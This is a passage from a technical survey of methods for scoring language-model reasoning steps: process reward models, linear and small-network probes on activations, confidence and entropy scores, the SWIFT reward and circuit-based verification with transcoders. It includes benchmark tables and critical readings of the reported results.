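The product also penalises length. If trace B had 15 steps at 0.93 instead of ten, its product would be 0.34, lower than A's, although no step in B had become worse. Deleting a step raises the product if the other scores stay the same. Removing A's second step, for example, raises it from 0.36 to 0.38, even if the argument depends on that step. The geometric mean falls from 0.78 to 0.72, because the deleted score was above A's average. A real PRM would rescore the remaining steps and might give them lower scores because of the missing step.

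*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how often such deletions change which solution best-of-N selects. The test replaced one solution in each pool of 32 with a copy of another solution, minus one step. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the selected solution changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product of the step scores than with their geometric mean. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

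On unedited pools scored with the Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean were about equally accurate. Each chose a correct answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH the product was right on 372 of 500 and the geometric mean on 369. But they chose different solutions on 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems. With a strong PRM, the choice of rule seems to affect which solution the user sees more than whether the answer is right.

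### Scores on mathematics

The *ProcessBench* score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions, a, and on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that accepts every solution has a = 0 and therefore scores 0. PRMBench instead takes the arithmetic mean of two F1 scores, one for identifying faulty steps and one for identifying sound steps.

The table combines results from Zhao, Liu and colleagues, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. The years are when the judges first appeared.

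| Judge | Year | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (classifier) | 2025 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (classifier) | 2025 | 78.3 | – |
| GenPRM-7B, one run | 2025 | 75.2 | 67.4 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight runs | 2025 | 82.6 | – |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 2025 | 83.7 | – |
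| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted, thinking on | 2025 | 81.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5, prompted, thinking on | 2026 | 80.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted, thinking on | 2026 | 84.4 | – |

General reasoning models outscore most dedicated PRMs on *ProcessBench*, partly because they write at length before they answer. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen classifier, which is much cheaper to run.

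Surprisingly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, has the highest score. Its result comes from a separate evaluation, and Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini only once, so gaps of a few points may mean little. Newer models may also lose points by being stricter than the annotators. On the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 with thinking off flagged a step before the first labelled error in 42% of the faulty solutions. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may be flaws that the annotators let pass.

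GPRM-14B scores 5.8 points higher than o1-mini on PRMBench. The general models in that comparison all date from 2024, so it is unclear whether specialised training still gives an advantage on this benchmark.

### Scores outside mathematics

A PRM trained on mathematics is much worse at finding errors in other subjects. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, and had people mark the first error in each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to an average of 37.4 on the new problems. The score of Gemini 3.8 Flash, with thinking off, fell from 83.4 to 63.8.

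Longer solutions may explain part of the drop. The new solutions average 13.7 steps, nearly twice the average in *ProcessBench*, so there are more places to flag the wrong step. But the PRM lost about twice as many points as Gemini on the same material, which suggests that its skill is more specific to mathematics.

The two kinds of judge also make different mistakes. On faulty solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The general models raised more false alarms, flagging an earlier step in 29% of cases, compared with 23% for the PRMs. The PRMs did worst on errors of knowledge, such as a false claim about biology, missing 67% of them. Mathematics problems do little to train a judge to spot such errors.

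Training on other subjects has helped only a little. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on several subjects, averaged 34.1 on the new problems, compared with 26.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) produced training data from formal planning problems, and the PRM trained on this data averaged 28.8.

Results in medicine are more encouraging. Zheng, Wang and colleagues inserted errors into sound medical reasoning and had physicians review the results. Their Qwen3-8B PRM, trained on 6,870 questions built this way, scored 86.6 on the PRMBench metric, while GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted models, scored 75.4. The training and test errors came from the same process, so the PRM may have partly learned to recognize patterns specific to that process. Even so, it missed nearly half of the cases where a prerequisite step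 was absent and about a third of those where a safety check was missing, errors that leave no false sentence to detect.

The medical PRM transferred to mathematics better than the mathematics PRMs transferred to medicine. Without further training, it beat six of nine PRMs trained on mathematics on both ProcessBench and PRMBench. The mathematics PRMs missed most of the clinical errors. One possible reason is that medical reasoning includes some arithmetic and logic, while mathematics doesn't require medical knowledge.

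### Generators that already check their own work

Early PRMs scored steps from generators that rarely checked their own work. PRMs still improve accuracy with such generators, but not always by more than methods that need less compute, such as majority voting. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 41.0% for a single solution and 48.0% for a majority vote. Selecting a solution with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also gave 48.0%, while selecting with GPRM-14B gave 51.0%.

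Reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B check and revise their work as they write, so a PRM may help them less. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and seven generators. At each step, the generator proposed five continuations, and the one the PRM scored highest became the next step. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the generators solved in one attempt without the PRM and with its guidance.

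| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (standard) | 17 → 25 | 40 → 55 | 11 → 16 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (standard) | 11 → 19 | 36 → 48 | 11 → 20 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48 | 74 → 73 | 34 → 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46 | 72 → 70 | 15 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 42 | 54 → 49 | 15 → 14 |

Guidance improved all four standard models on all three benchmarks. For the reasoning models, eight of the nine results got worse. Most of these drops could individually be due to chance, but their consistency suggests that guidance did slight harm. The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 24% to 42%. Without guidance, the model solved only 32% of the problems even when given four attempts at each. This result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that guidance never helps reasoning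 models.

Dontsov and colleagues attribute the failure to the style of reasoning traces, which differs from the text the PRM probably saw in training. They fitted linear models to predict the PRM's scores from its activations. For reasoning traces, activations from the second layer explained over 60% of the variation in scores. For standard solutions, early layers explained almost none of the variation. This suggests the scores for reasoning traces depend partly on simple surface features.

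Dontsov and colleagues also broke down the activations of a middle layer into more interpretable features and found 50 that were much more active on reasoning traces. Forty of these responded to formatting, such as white space, punctuation and unusual characters. This is weaker evidence, because features selected for telling two kinds of text apart would often be about style. They did not remove the features to see whether the scores changed.

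The experiment tested one PRM, used in one way. A PRM trained on long reasoning traces might do better. So might a PRM used to choose among finished solutions, since it wouldn't have to rate a short fragment of an argument that the generator may be about to revise.

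## Scoring steps with a probe on the model's activations

PRMs can misjudge steps when a generator writes in an unfamiliar style, as Dontsov and colleagues found with reasoning models. A probe initially avoids this problem because developers train it on traces from the generator it will judge.

### Building a probe

Developers first have the generator attempt problems with known answers, usually several times each. Repeated attempts at one problem often include both right and wrong solutions, which a probe that detects only the problem's difficulty cannot separate. Guo and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems per dataset.

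At two bytes per number, storing the activations from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or about 3.8 terabytes for 48,000 solutions of 300 tokens each. Storing only one layer's vector at the end of each step, with ten steps per solution, reduces this to about 4 gigabytes.

The choice of layer often matters less than expected. Guo and colleagues' linear classifier did about equally well at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) got its best results from the upper layers of Qwen3 models, though not always from the last one. The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's vector, so a vector from a slightly earlier layer may hold more information about the reasoning. Developers can compare layers on validation problems, or join the vectors from several layers into one long vector.

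A probe usually takes the vector at the last token of a step. The generator computes this vector from all the text so far, but a few thousand numbers need not preserve every detail. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) overstates this when it argues that the vector encodes all of that text. The alternative is to pool the vectors of all the tokens in the step, for example by averaging them. An average depends less on one token but can dilute a local mistake, since a wrong digit in a 40-token step contributes only one-fortieth of the average.

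Let hₜ be the resulting vector for step t. A linear probe computes

pₜ = σ( w · hₜ + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far hₜ lies along it. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant b. Developers can fit these with the same cross-entropy loss as a PRM, while the generator stays frozen. Even a linear probe can overfit when labelled examples are scarce. Guo and colleagues saw their classifier overfit and reduced each vector to 50 numbers before fitting the classifier.

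The training labels determine what the score means. With labels for local validity, the probe estimates the chance that a step is correct. If developers label every step by whether the trace's final answer is correct, the rest of the trace acts as a single rollout from that step, and the probe estimates continuation value to the extent that it can be predicted from hₜ. This method takes little labeling effort, but it gives a sound step a bad label whenever the trace ends in a wrong answer.

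Developers also need to check calibration, meaning whether steps that score about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of correct items, weighted by the bin's size n_b out of n:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | share correct in b − mean score in b |

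Training with class weights can damage calibration. If correct steps count half as much as wrong ones in the loss, a step with a 0.8 probability of being correct gets a score of about 0.67, because the weighting halves its odds from 4:1 to 2:1. Refitting the scale and constant inside σ on separate, unweighted data can correct this.

Finally, all traces from one problem must go together in either the training set or the test set. Suppose the generator fails a problem on all eight attempts, and a random split puts six of those traces in the training set and two in the test set. The probe can get the last two right by recognising the problem, without detecting anything about the reasoning. Li and Zhu kept training and test problems separate for this or a similar reason, as did Guo and colleagues.

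Unlike a linear probe, which scores one vector at a time, a small transformer can compare the vectors of several steps. Li and Zhu's transformer has about two million parameters and gives one score to a whole solution. On GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, giving it every step's vector instead of only the last raised its AUROC within a problem from 0.691 to 0.714, but best-of-eight accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.3%. The generator's attention had presumably already carried much of the relevant information from the earlier steps into the last vector. The transformer by Ni and colleagues scores individual steps rather than whole solutions.

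### The generator's own activations and a reader's

A probe can also use activations from another model that reads the finished trace. As with a PRM, these activations differ from the generator's, even though the text is the same. Suppose the generator writes "17" after giving 17 a probability of 0.40 and 19 a probability of 0.35. Its activations carry this uncertainty, since the language-modelling head computes the probabilities from them. The reader's activations carry information about what the reader would have written. A stronger reader, for example, might give 17 almost no probability because its own calculation leads to 19.

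A PRM is a reader with extra training. One could also freeze the reader and train only a probe, but the probe would still use the reader's activations.

Datasets such as PRM800K contain text and labels but no activations. Recomputing the activations a model had while generating a solution requires the same weights, the same prompt and exactly the same tokens. Outsiders cannot do this for PRM800K, because its solutions came from a model fine-tuned from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not published. Running Llama over the solutions gives only Llama's activations from processing the text. *ProcessBench* includes solutions from open models, but a second model changed their line breaks, so even the right weights would give somewhat different activations from the originals.

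A model's activations can still help rank solutions that another model wrote. *CLUE* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) tested this on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. It ranked solutions by how close the reading model's activations were to their average for solutions known to be right. With Nemotron-1.5B as the reader, accuracy on DeepSeek-7B's solutions was 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for a majority vote. With Polaris-4B as the reader, accuracy on Qwen3-4B's solutions was 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B read its own. Each gain is one problem out of 30. Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to the reinforcement learning that both readers had undergone, but the test is too small to establish this.

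### Probing intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then generate thousands more tokens checking it or trying other methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer is correct in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. The probes score answers rather than steps, so a correct answer reached through a faulty argument counts as correct.

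They used six open reasoning models and four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the known answer. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. Average chunk length ranged from about 270 to 1,840 tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

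The input e was the last layer's vector at the chunk's last token. The probe was either linear or had one small hidden layer:

p = σ( ReLU( eW₁ + b₁ )W₂ + b₂ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried many settings and chose the probe with the fewest parameters from the ten most accurate on validation data. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. They appear to have split the training and validation data by chunk, which could have influenced the choice of settings, but the test problems were separate.

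For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The highest AUROC, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Plain accuracy is less informative. The MATH probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 80% accurate, but about 77% of the answers in its training data were correct. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B was 83% accurate but accepted nearly every answer.

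The probes were well calibrated on GSM8K, where the ECE was at most 0.05 for every model. Across all 24 combinations, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, although the paper describes it as below 0.1. The next table shows how the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probes transferred to other datasets, with the AUROC first and the ECE in brackets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
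| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes trained on GSM8K and MATH each worked almost as well on the other dataset, but the GSM8K probe was close to guessing on logic questions. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its scores were off by 31 percentage points on average. A system that stops at a fixed score would therefore need to recalibrate the probe for AIME.

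Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that a probe could predict, to some extent, whether an answer would be correct before the generator had finished it. On MATH, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at its best. The early predictions may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces, did much worse. The researchers suggest that training on long traces strengthens the model's information about correctness. But Guo and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy with the same model by averaging over all the tokens of a solution, so reading only the last token may explain part of the gap.

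A system can save computation by stopping the generator at the first intermediate answer whose score passes a threshold. The table shows the results on MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The often-quoted saving of 24% comes with a loss in accuracy of 0.4 percentage points, or about two problems out of 500. Using the scores to decide when to stop worked better than stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers. At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for the fixed rule with a similar number of tokens.

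These figures come from cutting short finished traces that had already been split into chunks with Gemini's help. A live system would need to detect when the generator has reached an answer without that help. The real saving might also be slightly smaller, because a word like "wait" marks the end of a chunk only once the next one has begun.

### A linear reward for whole solutions

SWIFT, the method that Guo and colleagues built for best-of-N, reads every token instead of choosing one. For each token i, it joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector hᵢ. Two linear functions of hᵢ give a reward rᵢ and a gate gᵢ, which σ keeps between 0 and 1. The score of the solution is the weighted average

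R = Σ gᵢ rᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −4 and 1, and gates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is (0.2 − 3.2 + 0.1) / 1.0 = −2.9, because the gate gives most of the weight to the second token. Training compares σ(R) with a label for whether the final answer is correct.

SWIFT's size depends on the generator, from about 180,000 parameters for Llama 3.2 3B to 300,000 for Ministral 8B. Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each generator and dataset, on 48,000 solutions each, and tested it on 500 other problems. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B got 47.2% right with a single attempt. Using SWIFT to choose among 4, 16 and 64 solutions raised this to 55.4%, 59.4% and 62.6%.

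The table gives accuracy averaged over three generators and these three values of N, for five of the six datasets. The middle column shows the best of six publicly available reward models, which have billions of parameters. The last column shows one of them, EurusRM-7B, after further training on the same generators' solutions.

| Dataset | SWIFT | Best reward model as released | EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned |
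|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Code comprehension | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

The comparison with the released models favours SWIFT because it was trained on the same kind of problem as the test, with solutions from the same generator. The fine-tuned EurusRM-7B is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT's lead over it on GSM8K is small enough to be due to chance. EurusRM-7B was fine-tuned on pairs of one right and one wrong solution per problem, so it may have learned from fewer solutions than SWIFT did. The main results also leave out majority voting, which is often hard to beat. SWIFT clearly extracts useful information from activations with very few parameters, but the experiment does not show that activations are better than text when both judges are trained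 equally well.

Removing the gate lowered average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%. Using four of Llama 3.1 8B's layers instead of all of them made almost no difference, with averages of 74.5% and 74.6% over the three mathematics datasets. SWIFT also worked with only the generator's raw next-token scores, averaging 52.8% on MATH, so it can be used with some closed models that reveal those scores.

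SWIFT learned its token rewards only from labels for final answers. In the examples that Guo and colleagues show, the largest positive and negative contributions often come from numbers, the word "answer", the box around the answer and the marker that ends the reply. In one wrong solution, that end marker made by far the most negative contribution. Averaging the rewards within a step would produce a score for the step, but SWIFT was not trained to make that score reflect whether the step is correct.

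### Scores without a trained probe

Token entropy measures how spread out the generator's next-token probabilities are. If pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i, the entropy is

Hᵢ = −Σ_v pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

Token entropy needs no labels, and averaging it over a step gives a step score. But it also rises when the generator is uncertain only about wording. For example, an even split between "So" and "Thus" gives an entropy of 0.69 nats at that token. Entropy can also be low on a wrong step, because a generator can make an error with high confidence.

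Liang and colleagues tested a related method, DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the generator's confidence. On AIME 2025, with 64 solutions per problem, it scored higher than a majority vote for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (86.7% against 83.3%) but lower for Nemotron-1.5B (30.0% against 36.7%). Confidence may be less informative in weaker models, although the differences are only one problem and two problems, respectively.

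Chain-of-Embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, follows a response through the layers of the model. It averages the vectors of all the tokens at each layer, which gives a path from h₀ at the input to h_L at the last layer. Let M be the distance between two of these averages and A the angle between them. One version of the score is

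(1/L) Σ [ M(h_l, h_{l+1}) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_l, h_{l+1}) / A(h₀, h_L) ], summed over l = 0 to L − 1

A response scores higher if its path is long compared with the direct distance and turns little compared with the overall change in direction. In Qwen2-7B, correct responses tended to have this pattern. The formula needs no labels, but the researchers used labelled responses to find which pattern went with correctness. The score covers a whole response. One could calculate it for a single step, but the pattern might not hold for steps.

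CLUE, the method of Liang and colleagues, also scores a whole solution, but it needs labels. At every layer, it subtracts the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions. CLUE classifies a new solution as correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct solutions. With a single layer, this would be the same as a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two averages.

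CLUE's usefulness varied with the model that generated the solutions. On AIME 2024, it classified 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions correctly, compared with 55% for calling every solution wrong. For the stronger Polaris-4B, its accuracy was 81.1%, only slightly above the 79.2% for calling every solution correct. Liang and colleagues also used CLUE to select the best 16 of Nemotron's 64 solutions to each problem. A majority vote among those 16 gave an accuracy of 70.0%, up from 56.7% for a vote among all 64, a gain of four problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, the same procedure gained two problems.

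## Scoring steps by tracing how the model computed them

A probe's score can indicate that a step is probably wrong, but not which part of the model's computation led to the error. Zhao and colleagues designed Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) for developers who want to find the cause. For each step, CRV builds a graph of the internal features that influenced the model's next prediction. It then reduces the graph to a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to predict whether the step is correct.

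### Building the graph

Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. CRV replaces every MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output using a small number of more interpretable features:

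f = TopK( W_enc x + b_enc )

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, f holds the feature activations, and m̂ approximates the MLP's output, m. One feature might respond to multiplication, for example. TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. In the transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, at most 128 of 131,072 features are active at each token.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, adapted CRV to computer code and describe how the method handles the transcoder's error, m − m̂. They add the error back to the transcoder's output, so the model's predictions stay the same. The error also gets its own node in the graph, alongside nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. An edge from node i to node j has the weight

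w_ij = a_i × ( v_j · J_ij u_i )

where a_i is the activation of node i, u_i is the direction it adds to the model's vectors, and v_j is the direction to which node j responds. J_ij describes how the layers in between carry the signal. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the part in brackets is 0.2, the feature adds 0.6 to the input of node j.

The calculation treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph can show what information passed from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same software, also describes this simplification.

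Zhao and colleagues computed one graph per step, at the step's last token. They started from up to ten likely next tokens and traced the influences on them backwards through up to 4,096 features. They then kept only the nodes and edges that accounted for most of the influence, for example 80%.

A graph built this way explains what the model predicts after the step. For the step "7 * 14 = 98", the graph starts from the token that follows 98, so it includes the features that produced the 98 only if they also affect the prediction of that next token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead traces selected tokens within the reasoning to build a graph for each sentence.

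Zhao and colleagues also computed the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being scored. AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and from 0.759 to 0.687 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at about 0.70 on GSM8K. On word problems, the classifier may therefore be detecting that the next step is difficult rather than that the model made a mistake in writing it.

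### Turning the graph into a score

CRV describes each pruned graph with three groups of numbers. The first includes the number of active features, the probability of the top next token and the entropy of the prediction. The second covers how active the features are, which layers they are in and how much influence comes from the error nodes. The third describes the graph's shape, including how densely its nodes are connected and how long the path is from an input token to the output.

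A gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns to recognise wrong steps from these numbers. The graph's shape matters less than the paper's term "structural fingerprints" might suggest. Removing the third group lowered AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the first lowered it to 0.896 and removing the second lowered it to 0.883. Logistic regression on the same numbers did about as well as the decision trees, with AUROCs of 0.895 on arithmetic, 0.764 on Boolean expressions and 0.738 on GSM8K.

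### Results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

The table compares CRV's AUROC with those of two simple probes and the best baseline on each dataset. Energy is a confidence measure calculated from the model's raw next-token scores.

| Judge | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| Best baseline | 0.765 (energy) | 0.588 (top-token probability) | 0.626 (energy) |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.560 |
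| Linear probe | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.559 |

CRV clearly outperforms the baselines, but it would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it must also flag about 80% of the correct ones on both GSM8K and Boolean expressions. The Boolean result is also imprecise because only about 250 of the 126,624 Boolean steps are wrong, which leaves around 50 wrong steps in the test set.

The main comparison doesn't include a PRM, and neither do the appendices, which vary the classifier, the transcoders' training data and the position of the graph. It is therefore unknown whether CRV finds errors that a judge reading the text would miss. On the synthetic problems, a short program can check the calculations. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B read each step and labeled it, so CRV was partly learning to reproduce a text judge's verdicts.

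On about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, the Llama judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators 84% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 between the judge and the annotators and 0.42 among the annotators. Most disagreements concerned steps after an initial error, and Zhao and colleagues removed those steps from the final data.

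### Why the simple probes did so badly

The probes' near-chance scores are surprising, given how well the probes by Zhang, Chen and colleagues did on GSM8K and MATH. The task explains part of the gap, because those probes scored intermediate answers and could use a problem's difficulty. The model explains another part, because Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on which a probe by Zhang, Chen and colleagues also did much worse.

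Training was probably harder because wrong steps were rare. The Boolean training set had only about 200 of them, while a linear probe on one layer of Llama has 4,096 weights. A graph's summary is a much shorter list of numbers, so a classifier trained on it is less likely to overfit.

The probes read the average of the vectors in a step, but this does not seem to be the main cause, because Zhao and colleagues found that a probe reading only the last token's vector did slightly worse.

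The choice of layer is more suspicious. Each probe read the layer that did best on a small validation set. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, this was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before it processes their context. An average of these vectors contains information about which tokens are in the step, but not whether the step follows from the previous ones. The validation set may have contained too few wrong steps to identify a better layer. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how well a carefully trained probe would do.

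A linear probe also performed poorly in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026), which trained separate probes on *ProcessBench* solutions for each combination of generator and subset. A linear probe on the last token of each step scored 18.3 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, while a small neural network given the same vector scored 29.9. A probe's design can evidently matter a lot when there are few labelled solutions.

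### Transfer to other problems

CRV's classifier learns patterns that are mostly specific to one kind of problem. In the table below, the rows show the training data and the columns show the test data.

| Training data | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

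The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the energy baseline, which needs no training. Two of its other results were below 0.5, which means it ranked wrong steps above correct ones slightly more often than not. Training on all three datasets restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K but only partly restored it on Boolean expressions. The combined training shows that one classifier can cover several known tasks, but not that it would work on a new one.

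The results for code are similar. He and colleagues built a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model, wrote in answer to programming exercises. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, compared with between 0.51 and 0.59 for the best baseline. The baselines again included no trained probe or PRM, and the labels came from GPT-4o. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although He and colleagues describe this transfer as robust.

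He and colleagues also say that their graphs match those of Zhao and colleagues, but the two descriptions differ. In two-dimensional plots of their graph data, Zhao and colleagues found wrong steps clustered within a wider spread of correct ones, whereas He and colleagues found correct lines clustered within a wider spread of wrong ones. Both report a region that contains only correct examples, but the evidence for a universal pattern of error is weak.

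### Repairing a step

Because CRV's features belong to specific parts of the computation, a developer can change one and see the effect. In one example, Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 when it should have added the other 7 first, and its final answer was 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier had relied heavily on an unusually high activation in a late layer. Zhao and colleagues traced this activation to a single last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

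In a second example, the researchers strengthened a feature instead. Given (-(5+(4*9))), the model correctly reached 41 but then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. After they amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. He et al. report a similar repair in code, where suppressing one feature changed a faulty line in a binary search from "high = mid" to "high = mid - 1".

These repairs show that the chosen features affected what the models wrote next. They are weaker evidence that the features caused a fault in the reasoning. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next token, so setting a multiplication feature to zero may only have stopped Llama from writing "Multiply", leaving "Add" as the obvious alternative. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often repairs fail, or what happens if they suppress the feature when multiplication should come first. They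 also do not test whether sampling the step again would have fixed it. A few successful repairs cannot establish that the patterns CRV detects generally cause errors.

### Approximation errors and cost

The transcoders limit how good the explanation can be, because some of the computation always passes through the error nodes, which have no interpretation. He and colleagues treat a large influence from these nodes as a sign that the model is relying on opaque heuristics. It could also mean that the text is unlike the transcoders' training data. In that case, the classifier might flag a correct step for being unusual.

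An attribution graph can also lack a mechanism that one would expect to find. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" after proposing the answer 70. The largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words. The graph showed no meaningful influence from the 70 and no features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. The model may have written "Wait" without detecting a problem, but a check could also have affected the attention patterns, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed.

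Zhao and colleagues estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more resources than ordinary probes or confidence scores. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens with 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. At the stated sizes, the transcoders for all 32 layers contain about 34 billion weights, over four times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Once the transcoders are trained, CRV still has to build a separate graph for every step. Developers can skip the training if suitable transcoders already exist, as they did for the Gemma model that He and colleagues used.

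Kim and colleagues found a much cheaper way to use a graph. In theirs, the nodes are tokens, and the edges are the attention weights that the model computes anyway. For an edge e with attention a_e, they define w_e = −log a_e and calculate its curvature as

F(e) = 2 − √w_e × Σ ( 1 / √w_k )

where k runs over the edges entering the token that e leaves and those leaving the token that e enters. Suppose there is one edge of each kind, both with an attention of 0.6. If the edge between them also has an attention of 0.6, its curvature is 0. If its attention is only 0.05, the curvature is about −2.8. A strongly negative value can therefore indicate a weak link between two strong ones, although it can also result from having many neighbouring edges.

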